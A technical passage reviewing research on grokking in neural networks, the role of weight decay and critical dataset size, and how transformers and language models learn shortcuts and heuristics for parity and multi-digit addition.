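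$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \ln p_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct answer to example $i$, $\|\theta\|$ is the parameter norm and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight decay.

Now suppose both circuits are present, with strengths $w_G$ (generalizing) and $w_M$ (memorizing), and they produce the same logits on the training examples. The first term of the loss then depends only on the total, $w_G + w_M$. The second term depends on how the total is divided. Let $P_G$ and $P_M$ be the norms that the circuits need at strength 1. In a plain ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$, so a circuit of strength $w$ needs a norm of $w^{1/\kappa}P$. The weight decay term becomes

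$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(P_G^2\, w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\, w_M^{2/\kappa}\right)$$

Lowering $w_M$ slightly and raising $w_G$ by the same amount leaves the training answers and the first term unchanged. It reduces the total loss as long as the strength removed from the memorizing circuit cost more than the strength added to the generalizing one. For $\kappa$ below 2, the two costs become equal when

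$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

If the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm and $\kappa$ is 1.2, the exponent is 3, and the generalizing circuit ends up eight times as strong as the memorizing one. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the two circuits don't reach a balance, and the one that needs less norm takes over completely. Training accuracy stays at 100% in both cases, so the change shows up only on held-out inputs.

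Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with the same numbers. Both circuits were fixed tables of outputs, and training could adjust only their strengths. When the generalizing circuit learned more slowly but needed smaller weights for the same output, the test loss fell after a delay. When it needed larger weights than the other circuit, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that the three conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

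In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the weight norm peaked around update 200, when training accuracy was perfect. Over the next 1,300 updates, the norm fell and the generalizing circuit's contribution to the correct logit overtook the memorizing circuit's. Test loss started to fall at about update 3,500, and the network generalized well by update 6,000. This order of events fits the explanation, but the measurement counts everything shaped like the angle-based solution as part of the generalizing circuit, so it tends to overestimate that circuit's contribution.

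### The critical dataset size

The explanation so far assumes that the rule needs a smaller weight norm than the table. Varma and colleagues argue that this depends on the number of training examples. When an example is added to the training set, a network that already predicts its answer doesn't have to change, so its norm stays the same. A network that gets it wrong has to store another answer, which takes a larger norm if its outputs are to stay as strong. The norm a table needs therefore grows with nearly every added example, while the norm a rule needs stays the same. With only a few examples, the table probably needs the smaller norm, so the two norms should be equal at some number of examples, called the critical dataset size.

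Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a rule needs a squared norm of 400 however many examples there are, and a table with equally strong outputs needs 0.5 per example. For $D$ examples, the two weight decay terms are

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\times 400 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\lambda}{2}\times 0.5\,D$$

The lookup table and the general rule have equal squared norms at $D = 800$. The table's squared norm is half the rule's with 400 examples and twice the rule's with 1,600. The table's actual squared norm may not grow linearly with the number of examples, but the argument only requires that it grows. The earlier comparison of description lengths was the same, except that it used bits instead of squared norm.

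The factor $\lambda/2$ cancels from both sides. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both solutions without changing which penalty is smaller, so the critical size should not depend on $\lambda$. The comparison also doesn't involve the correct answers to unseen inputs. A wrong rule that fits the training set, such as "add, but never exceed 4", also has a penalty that stays the same as the training set grows, and weight decay can change which of several rules a network learns.

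To measure the norm each kind of circuit needs for outputs of a given strength, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained almost only one kind. They used random labels to get purely memorizing networks. To get purely generalizing ones, they used large training sets and kept only networks with more than 95% of their output in the angle-based form. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew, but the generalizing networks did not. However, the norms varied considerably between runs with different starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

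### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If a general rule persists only because it needs smaller weights than a lookup table, it should disappear when the training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset. The networks still answered the subset correctly but got most of the other pairs wrong, which the researchers called ungrokking. As they made the subset smaller, final test accuracy dropped sharply from near 100% to near zero, at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They also saw ungrokking on nine other tasks, and for most of them the subset size at which accuracy dropped again did not depend on weight decay.

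The strongest evidence for the efficiency explanation is that networks that had already found the general rule went back to a lookup table when researchers removed some of their training examples. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but here the researchers added none. If grokking were just a slow search for the rule, removing examples should not make a network that had already found it go back to a table.

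Near the critical size, weight decay penalizes the two circuits almost equally, and a network might settle on a mixture of the two. Varma and colleagues looked for this by training 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six showed what they call semi-grokking, a delayed rise to partial accuracy. In the example they show, test accuracy settled at 83%.

Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, because the theory is also consistent with every network ending up with only one circuit. By the formula for $\kappa$ above, a plain network with two or more layers should do that, so the formula is at best a rough guide to real transformers. Some of the mixtures may also have been temporary, since one network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed near 55% test accuracy for ten million passes through the data before it reached 100%.

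The critical size also depended on a network's history. Networks that started from the rule fell to about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed around 2,000 to reach about 70%. If only the size of the weights each solution needs mattered, both would reach 70% at the same number of pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

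### How long the delay lasts

Weight decay strength may not change the critical size, but it does change the delay. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive the delay from what happens after a network has fitted its training data. They use a squared-error loss and treat the target as a sum of components, which for modular addition are waves of different frequencies. Let $\Lambda$ measure how strongly the network's output along one component responds to small weight changes. Because weight decay pulls the weights down, the output always falls slightly short of the target. In a two-layer ReLU network, the missing share of the component is about

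$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ in units that match the scale of the loss. If $\lambda = 1$, a component with $\Lambda = 18$ is 10% short and one with $\Lambda = 2$ is 50% short. Components that the network represents poorly keep the largest errors, even when every training answer is already right.

These leftover errors continue to change the weights, which strengthens the component, while weight decay weakens it. The two effects combine to give

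$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda + 2\lambda} - \Lambda\right)$$

where $y$ is the size of the component in the target and $a$ measures how strongly the leftover error raises $\Lambda$. The factor $2\lambda$ in front means that weaker decay slows the whole process down. Each update moves training forward by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, the size of the steps that training takes. The delay in updates should therefore be proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

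Pracher and colleagues trained thousands of small networks on addition modulo 23, across an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. The time when held-out accuracy began to rise followed this law. A smaller grid of transformers showed the same pattern, although transformers break one of the theory's assumptions.

In the spectral theory, weight decay not only selects the more efficient of two circuits, as in the efficiency account, but also creates the error that makes the general solution grow. The timing's dependence on $1/(\eta\lambda)$ can't confirm this second role on its own, because Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the same dependence for linear models, whose features never change. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge this.

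In a separate check, Manir and Rupa varied weight decay for a four-layer MLP and a one-layer transformer. They ran each setting three times, for up to 400,000 updates per run.

| Network | Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average delay in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| MLP | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| MLP | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 |
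| MLP | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 |
| MLP | 0.002 | 0 of 3 (never fitted the training data) | – |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 203,000 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,000 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,000 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

Raising the MLP's weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 shortened the delay almost ninefold, close to the predicted factor of ten. The transformer's delay followed the predicted law for weight decays from 0.1 to 0.5 but showed no clear trend above that.

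The best weight decay settings, 0.001 for the MLP and 5 for the transformer, differ by a factor of 5,000, but much of the gap comes from the training methods. The MLP's learning rate was 30 times higher, and its updates used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. For training with momentum $\beta$, learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, Kim's formula gives the decay a time scale of $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, which is about 3,300 updates for the MLP at its best setting. The transformer's optimizer applies weight decay without momentum, so its time scale is $1/(\eta\lambda)$, or 200 updates. The two time scales differ by a factor of about 17.

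Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained three-layer networks on modular addition and division in 384 configurations, varying the width $H$, the share of pairs used for training $D$, the learning rate and the weight decay. In the 297 runs that generalized, the number of updates needed was roughly

$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

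Networks generalized about four times sooner when the data doubled, but only 1.2 times sooner when the width doubled. The efficiency account predicts the direction of the data effect, since a lookup table needs larger weights to store more examples, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect. The power law can't hold all the way down to the critical dataset size, where the delay should become infinite. The smallest training set in the study was 30% of the data, well above that size.

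Doubling the weight decay made networks generalize about 1.6 times faster, while the spectral theory predicts a factor of two. This gap doesn't refute the theory. The fit leaves out the 59 runs that hadn't generalized after 150,000 updates. These were most common at the weakest decay, so leaving them out makes the effect of decay look smaller. Kataria also measured time from the start of training, which includes the time to memorize, and included strong decay, at which the transformer's delay stopped following the law.

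These studies agree that the norm falls before a network generalizes on modular arithmetic. Kataria tracked it in 14 runs with a clear delay, and it fell in every one, to a median of 42% of its value at memorization. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, take the fall itself as the explanation. If nothing opposes weight decay, each update multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the norm shrinks from $N_1$ to $N_2$ in about

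$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{N_1}{N_2}$$

updates. They report that delays in their own experiments scale this way.

But the same formula badly underestimates the delays that Manir and Rupa found. In their transformer with a decay of 1, the norm at generalization was a fifth of its starting value. Decay alone would shrink it that far in about 1,600 updates, but the delay was 58,000 updates, so most of it must have another cause. A plausible cause is that shrinking a memorizing circuit weakens its outputs and raises the training loss, so the norm can fall only as fast as training finds ways to give the same answers with smaller weights.

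Two MLPs with the same weight decay but different activation functions generalized at almost the same parameter norm, but one took 54,000 updates and the other 180,000. This suggests that parameter norm alone cannot explain grokking, and *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also cites evidence for this.

### Too little and too much weight decay

Some studies describe a minimum level of weight decay below which networks never generalize. Kataria conjectures that the memorized solution is stable below about 1.0, so longer training would not help. The evidence is that nearly all networks generalized at or above this level and fewer than 60% did at 0.1. But more than a few networks did generalize at 0.1, and the limit of 150,000 updates may have stopped the rest too early. Manir and Rupa's transformer took 203,000 updates on average at that strength. Verma (2026), in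 *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, puts the boundary near 0.016 for small transformers and near 0.05 for an MLP. If the delay before generalization grows as $1/(\eta\lambda)$, any fixed training time will produce such a boundary, and its position will depend on the training time chosen.

An upper limit is different, because waiting longer doesn't help. In the spectral theory, $\Lambda$ stops growing at

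$$\Lambda_* = -\lambda + \sqrt{\lambda^2 + ay}$$

which gets smaller as $\lambda$ rises. Take $ay = 1$ and suppose the network needs $\Lambda = 0.8$ to get held-out answers right. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\Lambda$ can reach 0.90, so the network generalizes. With $\lambda = 0.3$ it stops at 0.74, and the network never does. At still higher levels the network can't even fit the training data. Both kinds of failure appeared in the grid of small networks, although Pracher and colleagues fitted the exact positions of the boundaries to the results instead of predicting them.

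The strength of weight decay can affect the outcome, even though $\lambda$ cancels when Varma and colleagues compare a rule with a table. It doesn't cancel when the alternative is a network with weights near zero, whose weight decay term is also near zero. In the illustration above, the rule's weight decay term is $200\lambda$. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of $\ln 113$, or about 4.7. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.024, a rule with weights this large has a higher total loss than a network that has learned nothing, even if the rule's answers are perfect. A weaker version of the rule might still persist for a while.

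The range of weight decay that works can be narrow. Manir and Rupa's MLP did best at a decay of 0.001 and couldn't fit its training data at 0.002. Such a narrow range can easily distort comparisons between architectures. Manir and Rupa report that plain four-layer networks never grok, but those runs all used a decay of 0.002. A wider four-layer network with a decay of 0.0005 and a higher learning rate grokked in all five runs. The ratio of the transformer's delay to the MLP's also rose from 1.1 to 1.9 when they gave each network its own best decay. The 1.9 figure is uncertain, because at its best setting the transformer averaged 24,000 updates over three runs but 51,000 over five.

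Verma found that four of 20 transformers trained for 20,000 passes through the data failed to keep their high test accuracy to the end, even though their training data had not changed. The efficiency account doesn't explain this result. If weight decay had already moved these networks from a less efficient lookup table to a more efficient rule, the account gives no reason for them to move back.

### Delayed generalization without weight decay

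Weight decay speeds up grokking on modular arithmetic, but it isn't always necessary. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay, although it was slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues call such cases the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest, but did not test, that ordinary training already has a weak tendency toward efficient solutions and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why weaker decay lengthens the delay before grokking but removing it doesn't always prevent grokking.

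Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that delayed generalization can happen with no weight decay at all, in a model simple enough to solve. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1. Its input contains one useful number, $\varepsilon y$, which always reveals the label but is very small, and $d$ random numbers $z$ that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

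$$f = u\,v\,\varepsilon y + w \cdot z$$

and training adjusts $u$, $v$ and the list of weights $w$. The random numbers in any finite training set happen to correlate with the labels, so the model can quickly reach high training accuracy by using them. Those correlations don't carry over to new examples. The useful part, $\theta = \varepsilon u v$, starts small and grows at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon$ and to its own size.

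With $n$ training examples, and fewer random numbers than examples, the time to reach a given test accuracy is approximately

$$T = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon\rho\,(1-\beta)}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta_0-\beta)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\beta-\delta)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{n-d}{n}, \quad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon\rho}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting value of $\theta$ and $\delta$ is the value it needs for the target accuracy. Take 400 examples, 360 random numbers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A test accuracy of 95% requires $\delta = 0.83$. If $\theta$ starts at 0.01, the model gets there at time 3,100 without weight decay. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ it takes until 3,900, and above about 0.00017 it never gets there.

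So weight decay lengthens the delay here, whereas it shortens the delay on modular arithmetic. The efficiency account can explain the difference. Because the useful number is so small, $u$ and $v$ must each be about 10 to make full use of it, for a squared norm of 200. The weights on the random numbers have a squared norm of only about 9. The general rule therefore needs a larger norm than the lookup-table solution in this model, and weight decay works against it. The delay itself comes entirely from the third condition, that the network learns the rule slowly.

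In the proof, $\theta$ grows because of the error left when there are fewer random numbers than examples and they can't fit the labels exactly. When there are more random numbers than examples, they can fit the labels exactly, the useful part stops growing, and test accuracy ends up at 50%. Networks trained on modular arithmetic are closer to this second case, because they can usually memorize their whole training set. They also have to build the useful feature, which the model in the proof is given. Gning and Dohmatob have therefore shown that a delay doesn't require weight decay, but not that a network with a complete lookup table would find the rule without it.

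In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) develop a more general theory, with a condition for late generalization that fits both kinds of case. They prove that networks trained with weight decay generalize late if they fit the training data before their outputs become smooth between training examples, and then stay close to a good fit for long enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it leaves open how often weight decay causes the smoothing.

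### From modular arithmetic to language models

Large language models differ from these networks in ways that affect the argument. They usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they don't make thousands of passes over data they have already memorized. They also never fit their training text perfectly. Varma and colleagues point out that this makes efficiency harder to define, because their definition assumes circuits that each get every training answer right. A language model has many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, which vary widely in how large their weights must be and how quickly they are learned. The sudden jump in grokking depends on having no circuits between a table that is learned quickly but needs large weights and a rule that is learned slowly but needs smaller ones, so Varma and colleagues don't expect the same jump in a model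 with many circuits in between.

The effect of weight decay on language models depends strongly on how often the training data is repeated. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also tested ordinary language models with a billion weights. When these were trained on 96 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) once each, removing weight decay did no harm and sped up training. When they were trained on one billion tokens 96 times, removing it made them perform much worse on new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared decay strengths of 0.1 and 1.0. The stronger decay helped models handle repeated data but gave a higher loss when data was used only once, regardless of the amount of computation. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best decay strength rose with the number of repetitions, reaching 1.6 for a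 model with 30 million weights.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger decay steadily narrowed the gap between a model's loss on its training text and on new text. We would expect this from the efficiency account, because storing a passage lowers the training loss only if the passage comes up again. The evidence is still indirect, since a narrower gap means the model memorized less of particular passages but doesn't show that it learned a general rule instead. It is also little evidence of how the model handles text unlike its training data.

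In-context learning offers a closer parallel. Varma and colleagues cite experiments by Singh and colleagues in which transformers first learned to use the examples in their input and later switched to answers stored in their weights. With weight decay, in-context learning remained strong. Varma and colleagues suspect that efficiency explains this too, but they didn't measure the weight norms.

Weight decay seems to matter less once pretraining is over. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that changing weight decay during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower set of data, had a small and noisy effect. The paper relates this to earlier work in which weight decay helped models pretrained on limited data but did nothing when an already trained model continued training on limited data. If the delay scales as $1/(\eta\lambda)$ there as well, a short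 run with a small learning rate may end before weight decay has changed much. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, for example, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is a million updates.

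## Shortcuts and heuristics that work only within a limited range

Weight decay doesn't guarantee that a network learns the correct rule. Many trained networks learn a shortcut, which is something between a lookup table and a general algorithm. A shortcut applies the same computation to many inputs and gives right answers over the training range, but fails beyond it. A toy example is "add, but never exceed 4". Shortcuts in real networks are hard to notice because they pass in-distribution tests.

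### Tracking a state without taking every step

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state after $t$ symbols, $\sigma_t$ is the latest symbol and $\delta$ is the transition table. The automaton for parity has two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone. Starting from even, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 produces the states odd, odd, even and odd. The transition table has only four entries but handles sequences of any length.

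A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a summary forward, so it can run an automaton directly. A transformer processes all positions at once, in a fixed number of layers that is usually far smaller than the number of symbols. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how a transformer can still track the automaton's state. They call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a "shortcut". This sense is broader than the one above because it includes some exact solutions.

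One exact shortcut merges the steps in pairs. Each symbol acts as an instruction, "switch" or "keep", and two neighboring instructions combine into one, so "switch" followed by "switch" becomes "keep". Merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, covers 128 symbols in seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for every finite automaton. For a large class of automata, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length, though longer sequences may need wider layers. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the ones in the whole sequence and the neurons after it turn the count into "odd" or "even".

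Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using at most a million random sequences of 100 symbols. There are about $10^{30}$ sequences of 100 zeros and ones, so a table of whole sequences would have been useless on new ones. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new sequences.

### Where counting fails

The weak point of the counting method is its last step, converting the count to "odd" or "even". Parity changes with every additional 1, so its graph against the count is a zigzag, whereas ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines outside their training data. Unless its neurons have periodic outputs, the network has to memorize the parity of each count separately. If half the symbols are ones on average, about 99.8% of sequences of length 100 have between 35 and 65 ones, so the network sees almost no training examples with a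 count such as 90.

When Liu and colleagues moved the share of ones away from the 50% used in training, the networks' accuracy dropped, and larger shifts caused larger drops. The errors came on counts of ones that were rare or absent in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network made no errors in either test. These results are good evidence that the parity networks count the ones, but Liu and colleagues did not trace the count inside them.

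Two changes to the training, used together, fixed both failures and brought the transformer up to the recurrent network's perfect accuracy. The first was a scratchpad, where the transformer wrote down the state after every symbol and could read what it had written. The second was a recency bias, which makes attention favor nearby positions, where the previous state and the next symbol are. Smaller changes, such as randomly shifting the position labels during training, improved accuracy on longer sequences but did not make it perfect.

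The step-by-step network needs only the four entries of the transition table, and any reasonable training set covers those thoroughly. The counting network needs an entry for every count from 0 to 100, and more for longer sequences. The step-by-step network is slower, because it processes 100 symbols in 100 successive outputs instead of one pass.

### Adding longer numbers than in training

Addition from right to left is also an automaton. The state is the carry, 0 or 1, and each symbol is a pair of digits. A network that learned this automaton could add numbers of any length.

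Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained small transformers on 30 million sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. They wrote the numbers backwards, units first, so that each digit of the answer depended only on two digits and the previous carry. They also labelled every digit with a letter for its place. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (shown here without the reversal). The labels help because finding the right digits is harder for a transformer than adding them. Networks trained on 10-digit numbers and tested on 11-digit ones often used digits next to the ones they should have added.

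With these formats and a suitable way of encoding positions, the best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. These sums were 2.5 times the training length, compared with 1.5 times in the best earlier result. The ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All of them reached a training loss close to zero and were perfect on new sums of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums ranged from nearly perfect to very poor. Changing the order of the training data also changed the results, and accuracy on long sums fluctuated during training.

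The scoring makes these differences look larger than they are, because an answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If digit errors are independent, a network that gets 99% of digits right gets only about 37% of 100-digit sums right, and a score of 98% requires getting about 99.98% of digits right. Excluding two runs that got almost no answers right, more than 90% of the errors were single wrong digits, so several of the poorer runs may have learned nearly the right procedure. Even so, the runs' perfect scores up to 40 digits did not show which runs would stay accurate at 100.

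A longer sum differs from a shorter one in several ways. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) separates these differences with a series of tests for tiny transformers trained on two-digit sums such as 49+07=056. The first test keeps the small numbers but writes them in a three-digit layout, as in 049+007=0056. The next tests use three-digit numbers, first without a carry into the hundreds (241+320=0561), then with one (289+173=0462), and finally with a carry into a new thousands digit (782+289=1071). A network that fails the first test has trouble with the layout, regardless of what it has learned about carrying.

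### Overlapping heuristics in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text and often have to answer without writing any steps. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, all open models released between 2021 and 2024, do this. These models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, so they have to produce the whole answer to a short sum at once.

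The researchers identified which parts of the network matter by replacing one part's output with its output for a different arithmetic problem and checking how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer, which takes only about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer.

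Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one of them is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If other neurons respond to "the result is even" and "the result leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5", only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three patterns. Another neuron, for results between 130 and 160, would then single out 158. Each pattern is too broad to give the answer alone, but the correct number gets the highest total score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

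To test the idea, they disabled all the neurons of one type. On sums that fit the type's pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on sums that didn't. Sums that the intact model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than sums it got right, but those neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer. The model had relevant heuristics for the sums it got wrong, but they were too weak or misfired.

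Nikankin and colleagues also traced how the heuristics arose, using copies of Pythia that its developers had published from many points in training. The heuristics developed gradually and accounted for most of the accuracy from the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. The researchers found no sign of a lookup table that a rule later replaced, as happens in grokking.

### Adding by rotation

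Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same kind of computation at the level of whole numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ largely through nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

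Each $T$ works like a dial that completes a full turn every $T$ numbers. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. For 36 + 59, the dials give:

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
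| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | about 95 |

On the last dial, neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but the dial of ten rules those out. All four dials give the same readings for 95 and 195, so the plain quantity $a$ is needed to distinguish them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that GPT-J uses this representation by giving it the wrong first number and then inserting their nine-quantity description of the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the network's own full representation. The result covers only two-digit numbers, and the mechanism might not work for longer ones because GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100. The description also misses some information about two-digit numbers, since it did worse on tasks such as multiplying by 1.5 than a general statistical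 summary with the same number of quantities.

### A separate circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found another kind of structure in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, in which some neurons' activity depends on the digits in one place, such as the units. In one example, they ran a model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but gave its units neurons the activity they have for 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, which is 578 with its last digit replaced by that of 773.

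In Llama 3 8B, such a swap produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of sums for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The swaps rarely changed digits other than the intended one, so the circuits seem to be separate. The lower figures show that the selected neurons don't fully control their digit.

Baeumel and colleagues found that the neurons that set the units digit do not also set the carry. They took the activations of these neurons from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12, and put them into 347 + 231, which equals 578. The model shifted mainly toward 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, rather than 582. Some other part of the network must handle carries.

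The heuristics, the dials and the digit circuits are probably partial descriptions of one mechanism. A neuron for "the result ends in 5" responds to one position on the dial of ten and would fit in a units circuit. In a check they describe as small and exploratory, Baeumel and colleagues looked at some of the strongest neurons in their circuits and found such patterns. A neuron for results between 900 and 999 was in the hundreds circuit, and one for even results was in the units circuit.

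### Guessing the carry one digit ahead

People add from the right so that every carry is ready when they need it. A language model writes its answer from the left and has to choose the first digit before it has written the later ones. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models estimate the carry from the next column alone. If the two digits in that column add up to $t$, the carry is one of

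$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The second value allows for a carry from further right. If the two values differ, the model has to guess.

For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the carry into the hundreds is 1 whether or not the units carry. The first digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is correct. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry into the hundreds is 0 or 1, depending on the units. The units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10, so the correct carry is 1 and the answer is 402. A model that looks only one column ahead can't determine this carry, and half the time it will start its answer with a 3.

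Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024) on sets of 100 sums. Both models got the first digit right 99% to 100% of the time when the tens digits did not add up to 9, but only 71% to 86% of the time when they did. Llama 3 8B did not have this problem with three-digit numbers, because it produces all three digits of the answer at once. But it has to write six-digit answers in two pieces, and it often made the same mistake on those. In 111,382 + 111,634, for example, the carry into the thousands starts two columns away, in the tens.

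The lookahead rule predicts these difficult cases well, but the models do better on them than they would by guessing. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to what they measured, but they treat the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give an overall accuracy of about 95%. Gemma scored 97% to 98%, so the models must be getting some information from the units column.

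A later account explains how. According to Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that errors in ten-digit addition cluster where the carry is a close call. In their model, every column to the right contributes to the carry, with a tenth of the weight of the column before it. For the first digit of 147 + 255, this gives

$$\frac{9}{10} + \frac{12}{100} = 1.02$$

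which rounds down to the correct carry, 1. If the network's internal value is slightly too low, say 0.99, it rounds down to 0 instead. For 147 + 293 the value is 1.40, and a small error does no harm. On this account a model should usually land on the right side of the boundary, as Mistral and Gemma did. The two accounts could be told apart by comparing sums whose tens digits add up to 9. The lookahead rule makes them all equally difficult, while the noise account makes those closest to 1.00 the hardest.

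### Small tables inside a rule

The addition method children learn in school also contains a table. It has 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and a rule for carrying combines them. A table of complete sums for numbers up to 99 has 10,000 entries but none for 100 + 100, whereas the 100 digit sums and the carrying rule are enough for numbers of any length. Whether a solution counts as a table or a rule therefore depends on the level of description, since school addition is a lookup table for digits and a general rule for numbers. How well a network does on a new input depends on which inputs its stored pieces cover and whether it combines them correctly. The parity network failed because it had no entries for unfamiliar counts, but a model can also get every digit sum in 147 + 255 right and still combine them incorrectly.

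Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has stored digit sums of this kind. Baeumel and colleagues recount in their study of digit circuits that the model adds along two paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path gives a number near 92. The second contains a feature, a pattern of activity with an identifiable meaning, that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This works without an explicit carry if the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the answer. When someone asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

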